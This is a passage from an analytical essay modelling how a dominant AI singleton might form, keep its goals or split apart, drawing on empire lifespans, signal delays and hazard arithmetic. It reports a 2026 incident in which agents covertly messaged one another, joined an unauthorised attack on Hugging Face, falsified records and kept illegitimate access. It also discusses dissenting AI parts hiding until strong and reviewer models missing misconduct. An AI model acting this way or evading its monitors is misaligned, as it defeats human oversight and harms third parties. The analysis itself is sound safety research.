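These conditions can make splits rare even where disagreement is common. Suppose that in any century there is a 95 per cent chance that some part comes to disagree seriously, a 10 per cent chance that such a part controls enough to survive alone, and a 5 per cent chance that it then escapes correction. The chance of a split is then about 0.5 per cent per century. Treating the chance of disagreement as the chance of a split would overstate the risk by a factor of 200.

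But a part that plans ahead can improve its odds by hiding its disagreement until it has gathered enough machines. If this raises the last two probabilities to 40 and 30 per cent, the hazard is 11 per cent per century. Anyone estimating the hazard therefore has to consider both how a clever dissenter would behave and how often an ordinary fault would occur by chance in a well-defended place.

### The case that goals can last

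Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that a dominant AI could keep its goals from changing. Lock-in is a state in which goals or institutions persist for very long periods with almost no chance of change. They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would make it possible to preserve a set of goals exactly and pursue it competently for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't predict that a dominant institution will do this, only that it could if it wanted to.

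Their case starts with storage. A digital record can hold complex values in great detail. It could even hold a complete mind, which later generations could run and ask what the values imply. Error correction keeps the record exact by storing extra information that lets a computer detect and restore damaged bits. Copies in many places protect the record from a disaster in any one of them.

Someone also has to carry out the recorded goals, and human regimes have often failed at this. Rulers die and their successors want other things. Soldiers and officials refuse orders or rebel. An AI doesn't age, so the same mind can still rule after a thousand years, and it can fill its army, police and administration with AIs built to be loyal. If anyone suspects that the ruling AI has changed, the institution can restore a copy stored at the founding to judge the ruler's decisions. With these safeguards,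 only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents could interrupt the institution.

The parts of a dominant AI could most easily keep the same goals if the AI stored those goals in a separate file and could learn anything without altering them. Protecting the file would then protect the goals. Today's language models have no such file, because their learned goals and their knowledge are spread over the same weights. A dominant AI built like them would need to limit what its copies learn, reset them often and have them check one another. At the extreme, it could forbid all reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. That might also hold back technology, since deciding how to use an invention safely often raises philosophical questions. An AI could perhaps accept slower progress if it had no rivals, but not if it still feared them.

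But exact storage doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In a discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one commenter quotes the proposal that an aligned AI could design a successor with so much error-correcting code that practically no copy would become corrupted before the end of the universe. The commenter replies that error correction can't provide this protection across levels of abstraction. That limited point is sound, because a computer can prove that two copies have identical weights without establishing whether those weights will produce the intended action in an unforeseen situation. Some agent has to judge the action, and in a hierarchical AI that agent is probably another copy.

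### Copies that check each other

Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of deviating in a given year. With a million copies, the chance that none of them deviates is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.37

so at least one copy deviates in most years. A reliable copy is not enough to make a reliable population.

Now put the copies into groups of three that act only when at least two members agree. If p is the chance that one copy deviates, and we assume that two deviant copies always agree with each other, the chance that a group fails is

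3p² − 2p³

For p of one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. In a million such groups, the expected number of failures is about three in a million per year. Over a million years, the expected number is three, which leaves only a 5 per cent chance that no group fails. Groups of five, which fail only if three members deviate, reduce the expected number over the same period to one in 100,000. Very high reliability therefore requires only a few copies per group, provided the copies deviate independently.

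It also depends on the AI repairing its copies promptly. If it checked them only once in 1,000 years, each copy would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of deviating before the check. The expected number of failed groups would be three, compared with 0.003 if the AI checked and repaired its copies every year.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of one AI have the same weights, so a situation that misleads one of three copies will probably mislead the other two. Suppose each copy's total chance of deviating stays at one in a million, but some of its deviations come from a cause that affects all three at once.

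| Share of deviations with a common cause | Expected failures per year in a million groups of three | In a million groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000003 | 0.00000000001 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If just one deviation in a hundred has a common cause, failures are over 3,000 times as frequent as with independent errors, and adding two more checkers makes no noticeable difference. Checkers with a different design would share fewer errors, but the AI would then have to give the same goals to agents of several designs, which brings back the problem of delegation.

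Whether an error in the copies' goals splits a dominant AI depends on how many copies share it. If all of them do, they still agree with each other, and the singleton survives with new goals. If only one does, the checkers catch it. The risk of a split is greatest when the error is shared by every copy in one region or line of work but no others. The local checkers then approve the deviation, and the deviant copies together may control enough machines to resist the rest. An estimate that assumes either complete independence or complete agreement among the copies will miss this case.

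### The case for rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson raises a different danger, that a system can become inflexible as changes accumulate. His clearest example is software, where new features and changing hardware lead to haphazard changes that make once-separate parts depend on one another. Each further change is then harder to make. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but owners almost always eventually discard large systems and write new ones from scratch.

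Legal systems also become tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But whole biospheres and competitive industries keep accumulating innovations while their individual members decay. Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. He presents such rot as a neglected risk but does not answer either question.

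Rot could split a dominant AI by making its central system too tangled to adapt. Distant parts would meet new problems and work around the central system to solve them. As workarounds multiplied, the parts would depend less on the central system and the goals they followed in practice would diverge, while the central system became worse at correcting them. Hanson also notes that large governments are freer to concentrate on internal conflicts as the threat of outside competition weakens.

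Firms usually fail by losing customers to competitors. A singleton has no competitors, so it might stay inefficient for a very long time without splitting, which weakens the comparison with firms. It is also unclear whether the risk of splitting grows with age. Firms don't seem to die at a higher rate as they get older, according to research Hanson cites, but he later added a 2023 analysis by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found premodern states decayed with time. If a singleton's hazard of splitting stays at 0.1 per cent per century, a split becomes more likely than not after 693 centuries. If the hazard starts at that level but rises by 0.1 percentage points each century, this takes 37 centuries.

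Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are mainly concerned with whether the goals survive, and Hanson with whether the system that pursues them does. A dominant AI could keep its goals and rewrite everything else, as software owners do, probably with much less effort than people need. But each rewrite creates a successor that might not be faithful. Suppose that the chance of a split in any year rises by one in ten million for every year since the last rewrite, and that each rewrite has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a split. With T years between rewrites, the average hazard per year is

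T/20,000,000 + 1/(1,000 × T)

Rewriting every 10 years gives a hazard of about 1 per cent per century, mostly from the rewrites. Rewriting every 1,000 years gives 0.5 per cent, mostly from rot. The hazard is lowest, at 0.14 per cent, when the interval is about 141 years. If better verification cut the risk of each rewrite to one in a million, the best interval would fall below five years and the hazard to about 0.004 per cent per century. The dispute between lock-in and rot therefore depends largely on how well an AI can check its successors.

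Hanson has written that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. A dominant AI could also stay adaptable by letting its parts compete for resources and copying whichever designs worked best. But the parts would have a reason to gather resources for themselves, and the winners would be well placed to leave.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

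Experiments on current systems show drift over much shorter periods. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue another goal as a means to the original one. They measured how far each agent's choices moved from a neutral baseline. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long time under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others.

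To find the cause, the researchers changed parts of the set-up separately. They found evidence that agents became more prone to matching patterns as the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, filled up. An agent that has spent a long time on one kind of action may therefore continue it even after its goal requires something else, because its context is full of such actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up study using the same code, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

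Such drift happens within a single run, while the weights stay the same, so restarting the agent restores its original instructions. This somewhat supports the lock-in argument, although a fresh agent also loses anything useful the old one had learned. The experiments don't measure what would happen to AIs that kept changing their weights for centuries. An agent can also fail over a long run by losing track of its task without adopting a new goal, which makes it unreliable but not a rival to its owner. *Inherited Goal Drift* cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens (word fragments).

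### Agreement among copies in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal model.

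Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. At most about 50 of that group held back. Most of the rest of the 500 non-participants were probably not active on the board at the time, rather than refusing to join.

The investigators describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another refused to disrupt Hugging Face's machines but kept using access it had obtained illegitimately. A third wanted to email an outsider, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it on ethical grounds. These are examples, not a full count, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents refused. Between three and six agents considered alerting humans, but none did.

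Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "peers doing it. We should continue." Majority voting would not have stopped agents like these, because it suppresses deviations only while they are rare and makes them more likely once they are common. If each agent had an independent 90 per cent chance of joining the attack, a panel of three would have approved it 97 per cent of the time.

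The agents were very loyal to one another. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own tasks to get information for the rest, much as Shulman expected members of a superorganism to do. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to sacrifice its chances when others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents free riding on others' work. This suggests that copies in similar positions can cooperate very well even when they disregard their instructions. The parts of a dominant AI therefore seem less likely to desert alone and more likely to desert together in a large group.

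The episode was short, though, and most of the agents had a common interest. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they believed the group's work could help them all pass. Even so, differences in their circumstances began to divide them. Agents that thought their own records would disqualify them were especially keen to alter those records. One agent asked the others to leave some work alone, then complained that another had overwritten it. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

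The investigation itself produced an example of shared errors. There was too much material for three people to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the incident. These reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second reviewer about the case, it also played down the act, replying that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had its peers' approval. The investigators found no sign that either reviewer was lying, and different instructions reduced some of these errors.

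Resets were less effective than they would have to be for the lock-in argument to hold. On 6 July, OpenAI wiped the system that agents had been using to communicate, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages through its replacement. When an agent lost its recent memory, the notes it had left on the board survived. Some agents had begun signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, and a later group adopted the practice from them. Restoring copies to their original state doesn't restore their goals for long if they can read what earlier copies wrote, so a dominant AI would have to control its copies' shared records as well as their minds.

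### Signs of internal division

One way to check whether the parts are diverging is to regularly give copies from different places the same choices and compare their answers with one another and with those of a stored original. If the copies' answers differ more over time, the parts are diverging. If the copies agree with one another but not with the original, the whole AI is changing and may not be about to split. Copies may recognise a test and give the expected answer, so comparing similar decisions from their ordinary work would be better evidence.

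The top level could also plant a violation and count how many copies report it. A fall from 98 reports in 100 trials to 70 would be a serious warning, even if no revolt had begun. It also matters where the copies take their concerns. In July, some agents that were worried about what others were doing raised it on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. If the members of a part ask one another for permission instead of the top level, that part is already making its own decisions.

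Copies of an AI may set up private communication channels well before a revolt. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. Such a channel lets a local error spread and lets dissenters find one another, but it doesn't prove that goals have diverged, since copies might set one up just to work faster.

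Control of machines deserves the closest watch, because parts that disagree can't split off unless they control machines. Warning signs include backups that the top level can't locate, power supplies that only a local part can switch off, and parts that ask for exemptions from resets or keep postponing them. One useful measure is the share of all machines that the top level could take back within a day, which it should test by taking some back.

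A part's own reports may show trouble later than any other evidence. In at least 7 per cent of the July transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified entries, although the cases the investigators found were all small tests. Electricity use and network traffic are harder for a part to disguise, provided the top level measures them with instruments the part doesn't control.

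## Whether size and distance loosen central control

To correct a part that deviates from central control, a dominant AI must first detect the problem and then act on it. Growth slows both steps because a larger AI has more levels between its central controller and the parts that do the work, and its messages may have to travel further.

In the earlier example of an AI with 8,421 programs, each supervisor directs 20 others. Suppose each of the 8,000 programs at the bottom writes a one-page report, and every supervisor reads 20 pages and sends one page up. The program at the top then reads 20 pages about the work of 8,000 programs. With another level, it would still read 20 pages, but they would cover 160,000 programs. It could ask for any of the original reports, but it would have to know which one to ask for.

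Each level of supervision also uses computing power. If checking a task takes a tenth as much computing as doing it, and each level checks the level below, three levels add 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1 per cent to the computing needed. If checking takes half as much, they add 87.5 per cent. An AI can skip most of these checks if it trusts its copies' goals. Otherwise, it needs more computing for checks as it grows.

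### How far one decision-maker can reach

No message travels faster than light. The table gives the one-way delay for messages sent from one place on Earth, and how long the wait would feel to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human.

| Destination | One-way delay | As the fast mind feels it |
|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth, by cable | 0.1 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 22 minutes |
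| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
| The nearest star system | 4.4 years | 4,400 years |

A question sent from Mars to Earth and its answer can take 44 minutes in total. A local part of the AI can refer a decision to the centre if the decision can wait that long. The delay hardly matters when building a power plant on Mars, because the machinery sets the pace, not the speed of thought. But if fast copies on Mars disagree about who gets the plant, they can exchange thousands of arguments before Earth's ruling arrives.

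Human empires give only a rough indication of how old news can be before a distant ruler loses control. Marchetti and Ausubel, in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, studied 20 empires and concluded that they stopped expanding at about 14 days' travel from the capital. Inca runners could reach Cuzco from the furthest frontier in that time. The British and Spanish empires went well beyond the limit by appointing viceroys, which Marchetti and Ausubel call a weak and dangerous solution. Their explanation for the limit, that people's submission to a chief lapses unless he renews it every lunar month, is speculative and wouldn't apply to an AI.

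A mind 1,000 times faster than a human does 14 days of thinking in about 20 minutes. Light can reach Mars in that time except when Mars is near the far side of the Sun. At a million times human speed, the limit shrinks to 1.2 seconds, not quite long enough for light to reach the Moon. At human speed, the limit is the full 14 days, in which light travels less than 1 per cent of the way to the nearest star.

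By this yardstick, a single decision-maker could run the Earth at any of these speeds, and at the middle speed it could usually run Mars too. An AI spread over several stars would have to consist of local decision-makers that share goals, unless it thought more than a hundred times slower than people do. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) also expects computation to happen as locally as possible. A computer the size of the galaxy would take about 100,000 years for each step involving all its parts. A central decision-maker could still set general policies, as long as they covered most of the situations the local ones would face.

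Distance also affects the suggested test of whether a part could leave and survive, which was a better than even chance of holding most of its machines a year later. If a colony 4.4 light-years away revolts, the news takes 4.4 years to reach the centre, and forces travelling at half the speed of light take another 8.8 years to arrive, so even a very weak colony would pass the one-year test. If every colony more than half a light-year away passes, the period used probably suits only the Earth. The period should cover the centre's response, here 13.2 years, and the war that follows. For copies running 1,000 times faster than people, 13.2 years feels like 13,200, which is ample time to prepare a defence.

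### Reward and threat between stars

Tegmark considers how a central hub might hold such an empire together. On Earth, trade rewards cooperation because some regions make some goods more cheaply than others. An AI that could rearrange particles into any form of matter would have little reason to ship goods between stars, so he expects information to be almost the only thing worth sending. The hub could offer its colonies answers to hard scientific questions, new technology, defence against outsiders, and backups of their minds that would outlast their hardware. In return, the colonies could work on calculations whose results the hub wouldn't need for thousands or millions of years.

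Delay makes these rewards less attractive. Suppose the hub can answer a question five times as fast as a colony 4.4 light-years away. Asking the hub adds 8.8 years of travel time, so it is faster only for questions that would take the hub more than 2.2 years to answer. The colony would answer easier questions itself. A colony also needs the hub less as its own computing power grows.

The hub can make threats work without waiting for messages if it stations enforcers locally, as Rome did with troops and loyal officials in its provinces. Tegmark suggests using guard AIs that are too simple to be disloyal. Such a guard would only check whether the colony obeyed the rules, and would trigger a doomsday device if it didn't. In his example, the device is a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, which explodes as a supernova if its mass exceeds about 1.4 times that of the Sun. The hub would place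 one just below this limit next to the colony.

A simple guard can't be persuaded, but a much cleverer colony might feed it false readings. The guard will also make mistakes. If each guard has a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly triggering its device, a colony has a 63 per cent chance of being wrongly destroyed within a million years.

Hoffman assumes that agents with the same utility function act as one, which implies that an empire of such agents needs neither rewards nor threats. Identical goals would remove the motive for revolt. Two colonies might still waste resources by sending ships to the same empty star, but they could prevent this by agreeing on a rule before they separated, such as giving each star to the nearest colony.

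The hub, however, would have to be extremely sure that the colonies' goals would stay identical before it could do without a guard. Suppose a revolt would lose it ten colonies without a guard, but only the rebellious one with a guard. The guard then saves nine colonies per revolt and wrongly destroys one per false alarm. At the false-alarm rate above, the guard is worth having unless a colony's chance of revolt is below one in nine million per year. Each colony can carry a copy of the founding goals and reset itself without help from home, but if everyone in a colony shared an error, other colonies would not discover it for years. The reply is therefore strong for an AI confined to the Earth and the Moon, where checks are quick, and much weaker for one spread between stars.

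The expansion of the universe will eventually end contact between distant parts of an AI's empire, even if they want to stay united. Tegmark estimates that dark energy, which makes the expansion accelerate, will push most galaxies out of one another's reach in about 100 billion years. He assumes that dark energy stays constant, but physicists don't know whether it does. An AI might delay the separation by moving galaxies closer together, or prevent it if stable wormholes are possible. Otherwise an empire that spans many clusters of galaxies is certain to fragment, though its pieces could never attack one another afterwards. An estimate that covers only the Earth or one galaxy can leave this out.

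### The best size when preferences differ

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) models a limit on the size of countries that doesn't depend on the speed of messages. A large country spreads the cost of shared services, such as courts and defence, over more people, but one policy has to serve citizens who want different things.

A simplified formula shows how the best size depends on both. Let s be the number of members in a unit, k the total cost of its shared services, h the rate at which disagreement grows with size, and d the rate at which the cost of distance grows:

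cost per member = k/s + h × s + d × s

The cost is lowest when s = √(k/(h + d)). The values below are invented.

| Case | k | h | d | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied preferences | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Uniform preferences | 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Uniform preferences, no outside enemy | 25 | 0 | 0.0001 | 500 |
| Uniform preferences, no cost of distance | 100 | 0 | 0 | No limit |

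An Independent Institute review of *The Size of Nations* explains that shared services can suit nearly everyone in a small, homogeneous population. As in Wei Dai's argument about companies, AI copies with the same goals largely avoid the problems caused by disagreement. A single unit is then best unless distance or something else makes size a disadvantage.

The third row implies that the parts of a singleton gain less by staying together than the parts of a large country do, because defence is one of the services that large countries share and a singleton has no outside enemy. The smaller gain matters little while the parts want the same things, but more once they disagree. With varied preferences, the same fall in k would cut the best size from 100 to 50.

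In Alesina and Spolaore's model, democratisation leads to secessions, and economic integration increases the number of countries because a region that can trade freely loses less by leaving. An AI whose subordinates have no vote resembles the undemocratic case, which favours unity. Integration makes a split more likely, because a colony that can buy answers and backups from its neighbours needs the hub less. The model also produces more countries than is efficient, and the working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* adds that a suitable redistribution scheme could prevent this. A hub could likewise give its most dissatisfied parts extra resources to persuade them to stay.

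### How long empires lasted

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 ancient empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, which lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans followed an exponential distribution, so an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. At that average, the risk is about 0.45 per cent per year, or 37 per cent per century.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires. The exponential curve fitted again, but the average lifespan was 298 years, which lowers the estimated risk of an empire ending to 29 per cent per century. Empires that lasted less than the average typically stayed near their greatest size until they ended, so a centre's continued hold on its territory did not show that the empire would last.

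The analysis Hanson cites, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found instead that across hundreds of premodern states, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. Pooling different empires might hide such ageing, because the fragile ones collapse early and the older group is left with the sturdy ones. But the worst version of Hanson's rot would require a risk that keeps rising for thousands of years, and neither pattern supports that.

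These rates include endings other than fragmentation. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, notes that historians count very different events as the end of a state, from total collapse to a change of dynasty. If a general seizes the throne and keeps the provinces, the empire has a new ruler but has not split. Many empires ended because a neighbour conquered them, which can't happen to a singleton.

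*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states in the Old World and distinguishes conquest from internal crisis. About 30 per cent of the simulated states ended in an internal crisis, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If the same share applied to Arbesman's empires, their risk of internal collapse would be about 13 per cent per century. But the largest simulated empires all ended in internal crisis, and they did not last correspondingly longer. A human empire with no rivals might therefore face a 13 to 37 per cent risk of internal collapse per century.

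### Which causes an AI would share

Succession was a recurring danger for empires. As an example of unrest in a powerful state, *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* cites Persia, which was at its peak under Darius but faced revolts in Babylonia and Egypt early in the reign of his son Xerxes. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate, with half over within ten years. That implies about seven successions per century. If each had a 2 per cent chance of splitting the empire, the total risk would be 13 per cent per century. An AI that never replaced its top level would avoid this danger. One that upgraded its top level every year would need to cut the risk per upgrade to about 0.14 per cent to keep the total at 13 per cent.

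In the simulation of farming states, the largest empires break up because elites compete for high positions, and the number of people seeking them eventually exceeds the number available. A hierarchical AI can avoid this by creating only the copies it has work for, and its copies have no reason to compete for rank while they share its goals. A merged AI would be more vulnerable to this competition if its founders had kept agents loyal to them.

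Distance would weaken an AI's central control much less than it weakened Rome's or Spain's, as long as the AI stayed on Earth. If the AI spread to other stars, distance would be a bigger problem for it than for any human empire. The Portuguese court moved to Brazil when Napoleon threatened Lisbon, and Brazil declared independence after the court went home. A distant colony with its own copy of the AI's top level would be in a similar position to Brazil, since it would already have everything it needed to govern itself.

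A singleton would certainly have no outside enemy left. According to *Spread of the cycles*, war favored larger states over smaller ones, and that pressure disappears once there is nobody left to fight. It also attributes China's early unity to a single core of rich farmland in the north, and Europe's division to barriers between its productive regions. An AI with most of its machines in one place would have a similar core, from which it could overpower any rebellious part. Colonies around many similar stars would be more like Europe's separated regions.

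If half of the internal collapses came from succession and competition among elites, and a dominant AI on Earth would escape both, the range of 13 to 37 per cent per century falls to between 7 and 20 per cent. This is still a weak guide, because human empires ruled subjects who had never shared their goals, and because it is unclear whether a century means the same thing for a fast AI. If quarrels and upgrades happen 1,000 times as fast, the AI goes through a century's worth of them in about five weeks, while asteroids and failing stars remain as frequent as before. An estimate that multiplies the signal delay to Mars by 1,000 but leaves the lifespans of empires in ordinary years is therefore inconsistent. Writing the assumed speed of thought beside every figure given in years would reveal the mistake.

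## Combining the conditions into a long-run estimate

The conditions examined so far affect the long-run estimate through two hazard rates, one for collapse into a singleton and one for a singleton splitting. Both rates should be per calendar year and assume the same speed of thought.

### Building the two hazards

A singleton can form through conquest, through agreement, or because one AI outgrows the rest. If the yearly chance of each is small, the collapse hazard is roughly their sum. Suppose that about once in 20 years some AI gains a lead large enough to tempt it, and that it attacks in 40 per cent of these cases. Half of the attacks succeed in spite of coalitions, and half of the successes leave one hierarchy instead of several. The yearly chance of conquest is then

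0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. If the AIs also have a 0.4 per cent chance each year of merging or building an enforcer that none of them could escape, and a 0.1 per cent chance that one outgrows the others, the collapse hazard is 1 per cent a year.

Each probability in the product must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Leaders that choose to attack usually have better odds than leaders that hold back, so using the average leader's chance of winning would underestimate the hazard.

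For a dominant AI on Earth, the earlier examples gave a splitting hazard of 0.5 per cent per century if dissent arises only from ordinary faults and 11 per cent if dissenting parts plan ahead. Based on the history of empires, the range was 7 to 20 per cent. The examples below use 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent per century, which is near the top of that range.

| Condition | Collapse hazard | Splitting hazard | What would show it |
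|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's lead grows and rivals can't copy its methods | Up | Little effect | The lag covers more and more generations of AI, even on new and harder tests |
| An attack takes less time than the lag and the defence together | Up | Up or down, depending on whether rebels or the centre can strike first | In exercises, attackers reach every copy before defenders finish their repairs |
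| A failed attack brings heavy punishment | Down | Down, if rebels fear it too | Means of retaliation survive mock first strikes |
| Weaker agents combine against a stronger one | Down | Up, because parts can revolt together | Rivals accept real losses to stop a leader early |
| Decisiveness is above 1 | Up | Down, if the centre has most of the machines | The winner of one mock contest wins the next by more |
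| Agents can make reliable promises | Down for conquest, up for merger | Down | Inspectors find hidden copies, and treaty bodies gain the power to seize machines |
| Copies keep the same goals | Slightly up, because a large AI loses less to internal friction | Down | Copies in different places go on making the same choices |
| Machines are dispersed, hidden and self-sufficient | Down | Up | The share of machines that any one agent could seize within a day falls |
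| AIs settle other stars | Down | Up | Colonies can finish a defence before a fleet could reach them |

Several conditions that make conquest less likely also make a split more likely, because whatever protects a weak AI from a leader tends to protect a rebellious part of a dominant AI from its centre.

### Whether the collapse hazard shrinks fast enough

At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance that no singleton has formed after 100 years is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. After 1,000 years it is about 0.004 per cent. If the hazard instead starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 5 per cent of its value each year, the chance that a singleton never forms is about 82 per cent.

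The difference comes from the sum of the yearly hazards. When the hazards are small, the chance of avoiding a singleton is about e^(−sum). The shrinking hazards add up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is 0.82. A constant hazard has an infinite sum, so the chance falls to zero. A world has some chance of avoiding a singleton forever only if its yearly hazards have a finite sum.

| Yearly collapse hazard | Sum | No singleton after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ever |
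|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | Infinite | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 5% a year | 0.2 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 1% a year | 1 | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Shrinks by 5% a year, but never below 0.01% | Infinite | 82% | 75% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | Infinite | 95% | 93% | 0% |

A hazard that falls towards zero can still fall too slowly to prevent a singleton. In the last row, the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year, 0.5 per cent in the second and 0.01 per cent in the hundredth. A singleton is certain to form eventually, but the chance takes about 10^30 years to reach 50 per cent. Over a million years, a singleton is less likely in this world than in the second row's, even though the hazards there have a finite sum. An estimator who cares about the next million years should therefore calculate the chance over that period rather than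 rely on the limit.

The fourth row is probably the more realistic worry. It is almost the same as the second row for the first century, because the hazard takes 90 years to reach its floor. The floor might come from accidents or from inventions that nobody foresees. Anyone who claims that a singleton can be avoided forever has to explain why no such floor exists. Two possible reasons are that technology reaches its limits, leaving no surprises, and that the AIs move so far apart that none can attack another.

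### Adding splits

With a collapse hazard c and a splitting hazard s, both constant, the world moves back and forth between the two arrangements. Let M be the chance that the world is multipolar at a given time in the distant future. In the long run, collapses and splits must balance:

c × M = s × (1 − M), which gives M = s/(c + s)

If multipolar periods collapse into singletons at a rate of 1 per cent a year and singletons split at 0.2 per cent a year, the long-run multipolar share, M, is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. Multipolar periods then last 100 years on average and singletons 500. If the splitting rate falls to 0.11 per cent a year, M falls to about 10 per cent. At 0.005 per cent a year M is about 0.5 per cent, and if singletons never split it is zero.

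A world that starts out multipolar takes time to reach these shares. After 100 years, the probability that it is still multipolar is 42 per cent if singletons can split and 37 per cent if they can't. Whether singletons can split therefore makes little difference to an estimate for the first century, but it determines the estimate for later millennia.

A singleton can be unavoidable in the long run without being permanent. In the example, one is certain to form and certain to end, so the chance of avoiding a singleton indefinitely is zero, not 17 per cent. A split doesn't restore the earlier world, because any AIs the singleton deleted stay deleted and the new rivals are all descended from it.

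For a singleton to have any chance of lasting forever, the sum of its splitting hazards must also be finite. Amadori and colleagues include the view that a leading actor might be able to consolidate its advantage and keep it indefinitely. This view combines the claim that the actor could win with the claim that it could avoid splitting, and evidence for the first does little to support the second.

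Even a small chance of permanence has a large effect if only one of the two arrangements can become permanent. Suppose each singleton has a 5 per cent chance of achieving lock-in and the hazards otherwise stay as before. On average, the world then goes through 20 singletons, and the last, which is permanent, begins after about 11,500 years.

### Doubt about the hazard itself

Nobody knows whether the collapse hazard is 1 per cent, a tenth of that or zero. Suppose an estimator thinks there is an even chance that it is 1 per cent a year and an even chance that it is zero, perhaps because defence always wins. The chance that no singleton forms in t years is then

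0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^t

This chance is 68 per cent after 100 years and approaches 50 per cent in the long run. Averaging the two hazards first would give a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year and a chance of 0.7 per cent after 1,000 years. The estimator should calculate the chance under each model and then average them.

When it is uncertain which model is right, the long-run chance that no singleton ever forms depends on the probability of each model. Raising the probability of the second model from 50 to 60 per cent adds ten points to that chance, while raising the hazard in the first model from 1 to 2 per cent doesn't change it. It is therefore more useful to investigate whether anything could bring the hazard to zero than to refine the estimate of its present value. If singletons can split at a rate of 0.2 per cent a year, the long-run chance that the world is multipolar rises from 50 to 58 per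 cent, but the chance that no singleton ever forms remains 50 per cent.

The estimate would also change as years passed without a singleton. After 100 such years, the probability that the hazard is zero rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and the average hazard falls from 0.5 to 0.27 per cent a year. The average falls because there is more evidence that the hazard is zero, not because the world has become safer.

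### Later technological leaps

Much of the danger may come in short periods when a new technology changes which AI is strongest, whereas a constant hazard spreads it evenly over time. The first transition to advanced AI is one such period. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that even if several powers remained after this transition, a second leap in technology could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage and create a singleton. For example, groups of brain emulations might share power until one group developed a far more capable artificial mind.

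Suppose the first transition has a 30 per cent chance of producing a singleton and each later leap has a 10 per cent chance. Even if no singleton forms between leaps, the chance of getting through the first transition and five more leaps without one is 0.7 × 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If such leaps never stop, that chance falls towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each later leap, the chance of never having a singleton is about 57 per cent. As with yearly risks, the chance of avoiding a singleton forever stays above zero only if the risks from all the leaps add up to a finite total.

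Ord expects self-improvement to level off eventually, which would favour a limited number of leaps, but other technologies could still produce leaps after that. For example, an AI that kept its rivals from launching ships to other stars for long enough could claim nearly everything outside the solar system and later overwhelm them. A leap can also work against a singleton. If a new technology made small, isolated groups of machines easy to defend, parts of a dominant AI that had long been too weak to leave might suddenly be able to break away.

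### What forecasters and researchers expect

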